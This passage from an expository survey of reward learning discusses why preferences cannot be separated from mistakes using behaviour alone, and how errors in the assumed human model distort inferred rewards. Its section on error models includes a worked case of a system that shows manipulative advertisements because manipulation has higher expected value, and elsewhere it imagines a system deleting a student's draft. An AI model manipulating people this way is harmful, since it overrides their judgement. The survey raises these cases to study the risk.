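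Penalising slow programs does not remove the problem. With ten possible actions, the penalty counts against the greedy planner, which has to run the person's policy ten times to find the action that scores 1, but the indifferent planner runs it only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if planners have access to the reward's source code, the greedy planner can identify what the reward does and run the policy directly.

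Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each degenerate pair puts nearly all its complexity into one of the two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but the sign-flipped pair would pass whenever the true one did. A pair that combines the indifferent pair in some situations with the greedy pair in the rest could also satisfy this requirement.

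### The step without a proof

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are within a small constant of the simplest compatible pair in complexity, and that the sign-flipped pair is within the same constant of the true one. These results do not by themselves show that Occam's razor fails, because a standard simplicity prior halves a program's probability for every extra bit. A pair that is ten bits longer than another is therefore 1,024 times less likely. If the true pair happened to be the simplest, even the few extra bits needed to specify a degenerate planner could make the alternative's probability negligible.

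The argument therefore also needs their Conjecture 9, that a decomposition people would find reasonable is not close to the simplest one. They support it with three informal arguments.

Human irrationality is intricate. In experiments on anchoring by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable decomposition of behavior into preferences and irrationality has to specify how strong this effect is in each case, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It has to do the same for every other bias in every situation. This can be hard to write down even though judging someone irrational feels easy, just as programmers find it very hard to write down social skills that feel easy to use.

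They also argue that a reasonable decomposition depends on who is judging. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A decomposition that settles such questions would contain information about the judge as well as the person judged. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one that others accept.

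Critics have replied that none of this shows that the reasonable pair is more complex than its rivals. Human behaviour is complicated, so the simplest program that generates it must be long, and that program might be the true planner running on the true reward. The critics compare the problem to physics, where laws applied to initial conditions produce the history of the universe. A degenerate theory could leave the initial conditions empty and write the whole history into the laws, but few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless for finding the laws of physics.

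Defenders of the conjecture respond that a reasonable pair determines both what the person does and how far each action falls short of the best one, so its program must be at least about as long as the shortest program that outputs both. Unless there is a simple way to calculate the shortfalls from the behaviour, the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Critics reply that the calculation could be simple if brains produce behaviour by pursuing a reward through a biased planner, because the shortest program would then follow the same process. The dispute therefore depends partly on how brains work. Some defenders doubt that people have a single reward in their heads that drives what they do, in which case the simplest program might not divide into a planner and a reward.

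The comparison with physics fails because physicists can test a proposed law by varying the initial conditions. The observer in the theorem already knows how the person would behave under all such variations, so no further experiment on behaviour would show her which actions were mistakes. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says people attribute beliefs and desires to something in order to predict it. When the purpose is instead to satisfy someone's preferences, the attribution that predicts best need not be the one that serves that purpose.

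The results also depend on the programming language. Occam's razor would give the right answer in a language designed so that the character "0" stands for the true pair and everything else takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which converting one pair into another adds at most a chosen constant to its length. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since a short loop is enough to search for the best action. What makes a language reasonable in general remains an open question. But an observer would already have to know the true pair to design a language that favours it.

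Conjecture 9 seems plausible but is unproven. Even if it is false, a verifier would gain little. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so she could not establish that a learned reward belonged to the simplest pair, and she would still need a reason to think that the simplest pair was the true one.

### Better prediction does not separate them

Christiano, first author of the video-clip paper, reaches a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use the table to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He considers this problem wide open, and still very hard even when the human makes simple decisions in a toy universe.

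Christiano argues that accuracy, the usual standard for judging a model, is the wrong one here. A perfectly accurate model of the person in the cake example would choose cake 80% of the time, so a system that used it would imitate the person and never do better. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because the system needs a model of the person's mistakes to improve on their choices. The error model specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard. With β at 1, the system would discard the salads, and with β at −1, the cakes.

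He expects that describing how humans depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals will be no easier than modelling their behaviour completely. The usual methods also cannot learn such a description, because predictive accuracy doesn't show which parts of a decision were good. He thinks progress in cognitive science might supply an answer, but is more likely to reveal that the question was badly defined.

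Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, in which people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He writes that inferring goals can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Google's route recommendations fit this pattern because most drivers want to arrive soon and safely, and a detour has few possible explanations. The success of these recommendations is some evidence for the assumptions about drivers, but hardly any for using the same assumptions in city planning.

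A reader of the essay suggested that a system that is unsure of someone's preference could fall back on preserving their ability to choose. This might make errors less harmful, but it would not show whether the learned reward was right. A verifier would also need another way to check that the system preserved people's ability to choose.

A wrong error model can be dangerous when a system can change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that shows manipulative advertisements, sees people buy the product and concludes that they like it. The buyers may be rational people who have come to want the product, or people who never wanted it and whose judgement the advertisements overrode. If the verifier accepts the first explanation, the system will appear to have served them well.

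Such a system may have reason to manipulate people even if it thinks this would probably override their judgement. Suppose it sees a 99% chance that an advertisement would only override the person's judgement and a 1% chance that whatever they pursued afterwards would be what they truly wanted. Leaving them alone is worth 10 in either case. Manipulating them into an easily satisfied craving is worth 9 in the first case and 200 in the second, so its expected value is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, which is more than 10. The numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect this outcome to be common, because the system can choose the craving with the highest expected value.

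### Evidence from outside behaviour

The theorem covers a person's policy, so one way to avoid its conclusion is to use evidence that the policy doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who must call or fold against Bob. She has a full house that only four tens could beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, and Alice is rational under both.

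Suppose Alice is a program whose code the observer can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The code seems to reveal which reward she has, if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. A human brain has no labelled variables. In a discussion under a post by Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would not help unless someone also had a function that could derive the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from a snapshot of the brain. Such a function would have to contain the same kind of assumption that the behavioural evidence lacked.

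Neuroscience might help tell preferences apart from irrationality if brains contain an identifiable reward signal. According to *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the human brain has a reward function in the reinforcement-learning sense. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, is less certain. Psychologists widely accept that people use several systems to learn what is valuable, and if these systems use different reward functions, nobody has a single one. The reinforcement-learning framework may also be a poor model of how people learn and choose, in which case there may be no reward function to find.

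Even if researchers found a reward function in the brain, it might not be what the person wants a system to pursue. Butlin suggests that an innate reward function would respond to things such as food, injury and some kinds of social contact, while people have to learn to value books or particular friends. He notes that, on one view of reward, direct brain stimulation could produce a life that scored very highly. Most people would not choose that life, but rejecting the score for that reason means using a standard that doesn't come from the brain data.

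Evolution is a second possible source of evidence. Some apparent biases might be efficient shortcuts in the environments where humans evolved, and knowing this could help an observer guess at the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they consider plainly false. Christiano agrees that the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, and that this "isn't the answer we are looking for".

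The most natural remedy is to ask people what they prefer, but the observer can use their answers as evidence only if she assumes that they are sincere and know their own minds. Formally, speaking is one more action, and a complete policy already includes everything a person would say in answer to any question. If a person on the sofa says that they would be exercising if they were more rational, the indifferent planner reproduces that remark along with the evening of television. Watching television may have been a mistake, or the person may enjoy it and want to seem like someone who exercises. Speech can still be very useful to a verifier, but she has to justify trusting it, and people's accounts of their own values shift with details as small as the order of the questions.

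### How people manage to read each other

People routinely infer one another's preferences and often reach the same conclusions. Someone who sees a stranger pull hard at a door marked "push" will conclude that the stranger wants to get in, not that the stranger enjoys pulling doors. If the theorem is right, it must be consistent with this agreement.

Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to assumptions that people share, beyond a preference for simplicity, about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observing behaviour alone. A child might learn them from adults who say what other people want, but those adults' descriptions already contain the assumptions.

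Attempts to reproduce the ability in machines support this account. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, starts from the observation that people can recognise a goal even when the actions aimed at it fail. It describes a system that infers goals from both optimal and non-optimal sequences of actions. The researchers themselves supplied the system's assumption that the planner searches a little way ahead, acts and then plans again. Under that assumption, a failed attempt can be good evidence for a goal, because a planner with limited foresight would make such an attempt.

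Agreement between observers shows that they share assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true. Two people who both think the cake eater is weak-willed will agree that the person wants salad, and they may both be wrong. If a learned reward matches the judgement of a panel, it has passed a test that depends on the panel's assumptions about preferences and mistakes. A verifier therefore needs to know what those assumptions are and whether the people whose objective is at stake would accept them.

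## Assumptions that could separate preferences from mistakes

To identify someone's reward function, a verifier has to limit the planners she considers, using what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Most of these assumptions combine a claim about psychology with a judgement about what counts as a mistake, and data could refute only the claim. For instance, an experiment can show that people give the next hour more weight than the next month, but not whether they are wrong to do so.

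### Whether there is a stable objective to find

Reward learning usually assumes that a person has a reward function and that it stays the same for long enough to be worth finding. According to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, most widely used AI systems rest on the related assumption that a system that follows people's preferences will also respect their values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute both assumptions in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from values such as health, beauty or honesty when they have to choose, rather than consulting a ranking they already hold.

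In 1971 the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people a bet with a high chance of a small prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price for the riskier one. If each bet had one fixed value to a person, their ranking would not depend on whether they were asked to choose or to set a price.

A defender of stable rewards can reply that these people do value the safer bet more and make a mistake when they set prices. Choices alone can never rule this out, because they can only refute the combination of a stable reward and a particular planner. For example, a stable reward combined with Boltzmann rationality in both tasks implies that choosing and pricing should usually produce the same ranking.

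Even a stable preference may not fit into a reward function. The reward depends only on the current state and action, so an action in a given state earns the same reward whatever came before. Lending a neighbour the car on Saturday matters more to someone who promised it on Monday. If the state records only where the car is and who needs it, the reward function cannot express that difference. Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be expressed as maximising reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this requires each state to include all relevant history. A designer could add the promise to the state, but she would first need to know that promises matter.

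Assigning a value to whole histories would solve the problem with promises but make identification harder. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, they may like apples more, but a function that gives 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to every other fits just as well.

Gaps in a person's preferences are harder to represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither option better. If she valued the two exactly equally, a gift of 100 euros for moving would make her prefer to move. If the gift makes no difference, her preferences can't be described by giving each option a single number. A reward model fitted to her wavering answers would score the options equally, and a system that maximised that score would choose the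 move once the 100 euros were added. Experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2023), which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, found such gaps. A model can represent them with ranges of value, or with separate scores for freedom and security.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They also point out that raters usually judge how good something is as an example of its kind, such as how well an answer follows the instructions. A reward model trained on these judgements may measure instruction-following fairly well but still be a poor guide to what is good for the user.

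Even if preferences are unstable, something deeper may be stable. A person's idea of health may stay the same while the weight they give it against pleasure varies from meal to meal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps: people evaluate the options by each value, weigh the results against one another where they can, and then act. A verifier would then look for the values and the weighing process. They concede that decisions alone may not reveal these, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned about how people use words like "helpful". They want AI systems to meet standards for their role that the people affected have agreed on, rather than match anyone's preferences. A verifier could then check a system against the written standards, though somebody would still have to judge what they require in each case.

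### Biases with names and parameters

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer that someone who smokes every day wants to smoke, even if that person wishes to quit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to argue for modelling specific errors instead of random noise. Its model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value.

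A hyperbolic discounter divides a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay in days and k sets how steeply they discount. If k is 1, they prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow (worth 55 now), but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days (worth 3.44) to 100 in 30 days (worth 3.23). When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the 100. A "naive" planner does not foresee such reversals, whereas a "sophisticated" planner foresees them and plans around them.

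In the paper's examples of these planners, a simulated diner's route contains information that the final meal does not. One diner takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If the diner is naive, they must value the café more than the doughnuts, or they would not have set out for it, but not by enough to resist going in. Another diner takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated planner would.

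The model starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and calculates how probable each combination is given the observed routes. In one test, the diner ate doughnuts twice and took the long route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The 0.59 depended on the researchers' starting assumptions, and it rose when they assumed high noise was less likely.

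Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. When 120 subjects knew that the diner had accurate information and had gone straight to the café twice before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. The 71 subjects in a second experiment, who didn't have that background, favoured simpler explanations, such as the diner not knowing a nearer doughnut shop was open. In the test with three meals, 54% of 50 subjects thought the diner preferred the café.

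The 54% is weak support, because the paper's margin of 7 points either way includes an even split. If each subject gave one yes-or-no answer, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points. Even strong agreement would show at most that the model and people share normative assumptions, because the experiment tested whether the model interprets people as other people do. The paper itself calls for alternatives to human judgement as the standard.

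Data can refute parts of a model like this. For example, if people never reversed their plans, that would be evidence against hyperbolic discounting. But Evans and colleagues also treat the undiscounted utilities as the person's preferences, and no pattern of reversals could confirm that, because reversals show that the person disagrees with their earlier self but not which of the two is right.

An observer can also assume the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. She has underestimated the work and misses the deadline despite writing through the nights. An observer who explained her behavior only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing all night, and a system trying to help her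 might then delete the draft so that she could write it again.

### When biased behaviour is more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly.

The simplest case has one state and two actions. A rational person always takes the better action, whether its reward is higher by 1, 2 or 3, so an observer learns only which action is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, so the observer can infer the size of the difference from the frequency. Chan and colleagues prove that the gap in information can be arbitrarily large. In some families of problems, the rational person's behaviour gives no information about which of many candidate rewards is true, while the Boltzmann-rational person's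 identifies it exactly.

They then simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control, in 20 small random environments with 64 candidate rewards. With records of 30 steps, seven of the eight, each at its most favourable strength, allowed better inference than rational behaviour did. The exception was a model of how people weigh gains and losses. Many other strengths, particularly extreme ones, made inference worse.

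A driving simulation shows how this happens. A driver has to merge between two cars, and an observer tries to infer which of four possible rewards the driver has. The observer's error is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, so giving all four equal probability scores ln 4, or 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, and the error stayed at 1.383. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to them, and merged otherwise. This cut the error to 0.690, about the score when two rewards are equally likely and the other two are ruled out.

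Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. For a verifier, this benefit matters less than the condition it depends on, which is that the observer knows the demonstrator's bias. In these simulations, the observer knew the bias because the researchers had programmed it. They say they did not use real people because an experimenter would have to infer her subjects' rewards to score the results, and if she misjudged their biases, "we would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences".

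### Learning the planner where the reward is known

An observer who does not know a person's biases could try to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. This assumption alone does not rule out the sign-flipped pair, which fits the behaviour in every task, so they add another. In one method, they assume that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. In another, they assume that the person is close to optimal.

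The researchers tested the methods on simulated demonstrators moving around a 14-by-14 grid, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters, and the other three were short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. Each was tested with and without Boltzmann noise. In the method with known rewards, a neural network first learned from 7,000 demonstrations how the demonstrator turned rewards into actions. The researchers then held the network fixed and adjusted the unknown rewards in 1,000 further tasks until its output matched the demonstrator's behaviour. They scored each method by planning optimally on the rewards it inferred and measuring how much true reward the plan earned.

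| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% |
| Assume an optimal person | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that starting point | 2.6% |

For the optimal demonstrator, the method in the last row correctly predicted 72.4% of actions when the researchers moved the walls, compared with 62.0% for the method with known rewards. But its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the method with known rewards. This result supports Christiano's argument about predictive accuracy.

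Learning the planner introduced error, because a network only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the learned planner with an exact calculation that assumed an optimal person, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%. The exact calculation also did better on all five biased demonstrators without noise, although its assumption was false for each of them. With noise it could fail badly, scoring 8.7% for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. They concluded that the loss from approximation outweighed the gain from flexibility, and that better networks could change this.

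A verifier can test the assumption of a shared planner by holding back some tasks with known rewards and checking whether the planner predicts behaviour on them. She cannot run the same check on the tasks she cares about, where the reward is unknown. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong and think people probably have different biases in different tasks. Someone who plays chess patiently may shop on impulse. The method also needs tasks where everyone agrees on what the person wants, such as to win a game or earn money, so it starts from a normative judgement.

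### Choices made in better conditions

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a policy makes people better off. In 2009 Bernheim and Rangel proposed describing each choice by the options available and the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time of the decision or the default option. Their criterion ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when both are available. It therefore doesn't rank salad and cake for someone who orders salad a day ahead but cake at the table, or for someone who picks cake at the table four times out of five.

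To obtain a ranking, the analyst has to discard some of the choices, and Bernheim and Rangel want the grounds for discarding them to come from evidence other than the choices themselves. They discuss American visitors to Britain who look left, step off the kerb and meet traffic coming from the right. The analyst knows how the visitors came to misperceive the road, and so can ignore the choice rather than infer that they wanted to be hit.

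Kőszegi and Rabin rely more on people's choices, along with an assumption about what people care about. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and someone accepts a smaller prize to bet on tails for the next flip. If they care only about the money, the bet shows that they wrongly think tails is more likely. The analyst can then correct the belief and keep the preference for money. But someone who enjoys betting on tails would make the same bet without being mistaken, although further bets on other coins could make that explanation less plausible.

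For reward models, the approach would mean trusting some ratings more than others. A verifier could ask some of the contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues to judge the same clips again with more time and clearer instructions, then use the slower answers where the two sets disagree. Tests of attention or understanding could show whether haste caused errors, but not that slow judgement is always better. For example, a person who orders lunch a day ahead is free from temptation but may fail to imagine how hungry they will be.

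### Separating beliefs from preferences

Some apparent mistakes are sensible choices based on false beliefs. A driver who avoids a bridge may dislike bridges or may wrongly expect a traffic jam. According to Rawat and Rust, econometricians commonly handle this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. The analyst can then estimate those probabilities from data and attribute whatever they don't explain about people's choices to preferences. If the assumption is wrong, the learned reward misrepresents the driver's false belief as a dislike of bridges.

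Without such an assumption, behaviour provides far too little information to separate preferences from mistakes. In the Home-Shop world, two observed frequencies would have to determine four rewards, four beliefs about where each action leads and a discount factor.

When the reward is beyond dispute, an analyst can infer beliefs from choices instead of inferring the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of where professional tennis players direct their serves. The researchers assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form that beliefs could take. They then inferred from the players' choices what the players believed about their chances with each kind of serve. Comparing these beliefs with the results of real serves could expose mistakes.

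Surveys can supply the missing information about people's beliefs when the reward is unknown. If drivers say they expect a 40-minute delay on the bridge and the real delay is five minutes, the assumption of rational expectations is false for them, and the analyst can use the stated belief instead. This assumes that drivers report what they believe and act on it.

Another source of separate evidence is an exclusion restriction, which assumes that some factor affects beliefs or future consequences but not the immediate reward. Suppose a shop announces that prices will rise next month. If customers believe the announcement, the number who stock up now reveals how much weight they give to the future (their discount factor), because today's prices and tastes haven't changed. Abbring and Daljord proved in 2020 that restrictions on rewards can make the discount factor identifiable under rational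 expectations. A restaurant could similarly print calorie counts on half its menus. If diners given those menus ordered less cake, some diners had presumably misjudged its calories. But the restriction would fail if the label also made diners feel watched, and the sales figures would look the same in both cases.

Researchers often restrict rewards by assuming that the reward for one action, called the anchor, is known. In a 2026 study of online serials, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who quits gets zero reward from then on, which let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones. Rawat and Rust call the assumption of a known anchor "far from innocuous", as the wrong anchors in the Home-Shop world show.

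Preferences can be easier to separate from mistakes when decisions are made under uncertainty. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions and must trade one kind of error against another. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the probability of disease exceeds 20% must regard a missed case as four times as bad as a needless treatment, because the expected harms of the two errors are equal at that cutoff. Only her decisions about doubtful cases help reveal the cutoff. The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that the exact trade-off can sometimes be identified even if the person does not decide optimally. However, mistaken beliefs can still be confused with different preferences. If the doctor thought every risk was twice its true size, she would start treating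 at a true probability of 10% and would appear to regard a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

### Charity

Philosophers encountered a similar problem in the study of language. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out what a stranger's words mean without already knowing what the stranger believes. He answered that she has to assume that most of the stranger's beliefs are true and consistent with one another. In 1974, David Lewis extended the principle to desires. An interpreter should look for beliefs and desires that give the person good reasons for what they do, and that someone with that person's life could reasonably have. Daniel Dennett likewise recommended working out what a creature ought to believe and want, then predicting that it will act accordingly.

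The principle of charity excludes the strangest explanations of behaviour, such as that someone wants salad but always pursues its opposite. It is hard to refute because it is a rule for choosing between explanations. When someone seems unreasonable, a charitable interpreter looks for a belief or desire of theirs that the interpreter has overlooked. Dennett's version can fail by predicting behaviour badly, but this does not test whether it has correctly identified what someone wants.

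Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour resource rationality, a computational approach related to charity that treats people as making good use of limited time, memory and attention. For example, people can overestimate dramatic dangers because they judge by the few cases that come to mind, and they can rely on habits to save the effort of planning. The approach gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. Unlike charity in general, it makes predictions that an experiment could contradict. If more time and higher stakes never reduced a supposed error, limited resources would be a poor explanation for it.

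Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this assumption "may" avoid the problem that makes a preference for simple explanations fail. It rules out the explanation that people work efficiently against their own interests, but it can't always separate preferences from mistakes. A diner who always orders the first dish on the menu may be saving effort or may like that dish best, and the assumption can't distinguish these explanations because the diner is reasonable under both.

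### Two objectives for one cake eater

What an observer can infer about the person who picks cake over salad 80% of the time depends on which assumption the observer makes. Suppose the observer follows Shah and colleagues and starts with a task whose reward is known. She offers the person pairs of cash prizes that differ by one euro, and the person takes the larger prize 80% of the time. If the person uses the same planner in the restaurant, cake is worth one euro more to them than salad, and a system that serves them should bring cake.

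Another observer assumes hyperbolic discounting, with k at 1 per day and β at 1. She supposes that cake gives more pleasure tonight, by an amount x, and that salad makes the person feel better tomorrow, by an amount y. At the table, tomorrow counts for half, so the 80% implies that

x − y/2 = 1.39.

Without discounting, cake is better than salad by x − y, which equals 1.39 − y/2, so salad is better whenever y is above 2.77. If y is 4, then x is 3.39 and salad is better by 0.61, so the system should bring salad.

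Both observers fit the 80% exactly, but they could learn more by asking the person to order a day in advance. The predictions below use the same x and y in both models with discounting.

| Model of the person | Chooses cake at the table | Chooses cake a day ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 80% | 80% |
| Each day of delay halves the value | 80% | 67% |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 | 80% | 59% |

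A few hundred advance orders would be enough to tell these apart. If the share were near 59%, the first observer would have to admit that her cash prizes, paid at once, could not have revealed how the person treats delay. The second observer would have good evidence for her model of the planner, but still none that tomorrow ought to count in full. If the person thought it over and said that tonight matters twice as much to them as tomorrow, cake would come out ahead by 1.39 on the same numbers.

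## How errors in the model of the human distort the inferred reward

The two observers of the cake eater disagreed about which dish to bring because they assumed different planners. Any planner a verifier can write down for a real person will be wrong in some respect, so she needs to know how wrong it can be before the learned reward misleads her.

### Which errors a planner tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when a wrong planner does no harm. Let f be the planner that the learning method assumes and g the person's real one. If the true reward is R*, the person follows the policy g(R*). Given unlimited data, the method returns a reward R_H that would have led to the same policy under the assumed planner:

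f(R_H) = g(R*).

The assumed planner f is robust to misspecification with g if, for any R*, every R_H that solves this equation is equivalent to R*. Equivalence can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f would recover an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that f can produce every policy that g can.

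Skalse and Abate then prove a necessary and sufficient condition. If f would recover an equivalent reward when correct, it is robust to misspecification with a different planner g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the person must behave just as the assumed planner would with an equivalent reward. For example, assuming a β of 1 for someone whose β is 2 only doubles the learned rewards, which changes no ranking.

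The table shows how this condition applies to the three standard planners. A Boltzmann-rational person here judges each action as if they would act perfectly afterwards. A soft-optimal person, whom Skalse and Abate describe as maximising causal entropy, also values having varied options later, so they may often take an action that is not the best by reward alone.

| Assumed planner | Errors it tolerates if only the optimal policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
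|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and it can fail even when correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β, if the true one is positive |
| Soft-optimal | Those that amount to a change of reward with the same optimal policies | A wrong weight λ on variety |

An inferred reward can correctly identify a person's favourite option and still give the wrong values for the others. Suppose a diner picks their favourite of three dishes 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, however good the others are. If the dishes are worth 10, 9 and 0 to the diner, inference that assumes a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 gives them rewards of 1.1, 0 and 0. The favourite is correct, but if it sells out, a system using this reward will rank the other two equally, even though one is worth 9 to the diner and the other is worth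 nothing.

A verifier can't confirm from behaviour that a person meets the condition in the middle row, because that requires knowing which action is best. If the observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting is right about the cake eater, the cake eater takes the worse dish 80% of the time. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann planner would then get even the favourite dish wrong.

### A discount factor that is nearly right

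For all three planners, a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of where actions lead can make the inferred reward wrong. The proof for discount factors applies to any planner whose behaviour is unchanged by potential shaping, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next. In 2023 Skalse and Abate still presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

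Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a small error in the model of the human does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. They measure the error in the reward on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. Inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if the model gets the discount factor even slightly wrong, which is hardly better than the guarantee for a reward picked at random.

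Their explanation uses a person who can go straight to a destination or make a detour. Suppose the destination is home and the detour is to a pub, which gives a reward of a in the evening and b the next morning, while going straight home gives 0. At discount factor γ, the pub is worth a + γb. If γ = 0.90, a = 271 and b = −300, the pub is worth 271 − 270 = 1, and with β = 1 the person stops there 73% of the time.

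A verifier who thinks that this person discounts at 0.91 can exactly fit the 73% rate of going to the pub with a reward of 1 for the evening and 0 for the morning. But at 0.91 the true rewards make the pub worth 271 − 0.91 × 300 = −2. If the future ought to be discounted at 0.91, and the person's 0.90 is a slight bias, a system that follows the learned reward will send them to the pub when they would be better off at home. If 0.90 is right, other learned rewards fail. For example, a reward of −272 for the evening and 300 for the morning fits the same behaviour at 0.91, but at 0.90 it makes the pub worth −2, when the true value is 1.

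The example depends on large rewards that almost cancel. If the verifier knew that the rewards for the evening and the morning were each no larger than 10 in size, an error of 0.01 could change the value of going to the pub by at most 0.1, which would not reverse a clear preference. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still include the true reward.

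A mistake about where actions lead can reverse the inferred reward. In another of their examples, when an agent on a slippery grid tries to step right, it moves straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for every move to the right. Another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery grid and, with matching rewards for moves to the left, lead to the same behaviour. On firm ground, where the agent always moves straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. If the agent on the slippery grid had the second reward, a learning method that wrongly assumes firm ground would infer from its moves to the right that straight steps right are rewarded, when they are actually penalised.

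Small errors in the observed policy can do similar damage. With β at 1, a person who values cake above salad by 0.01 picks cake 50.25% of the time, and one who values salad above cake by the same amount picks cake 49.75% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that requiring rewards to have a minimum size, so as to exclude such weak preferences, does not help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, with only a small remainder that determines which policies are better.

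### When the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also prove a worst case. They describe a reward by parameters θ and measure the error in the assumed planner by the KL divergence, which is 0 when the planner gives every action its true probability and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. For any data on continuous actions and any divergence above 0, they can construct a hypothetical person for whom the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible.

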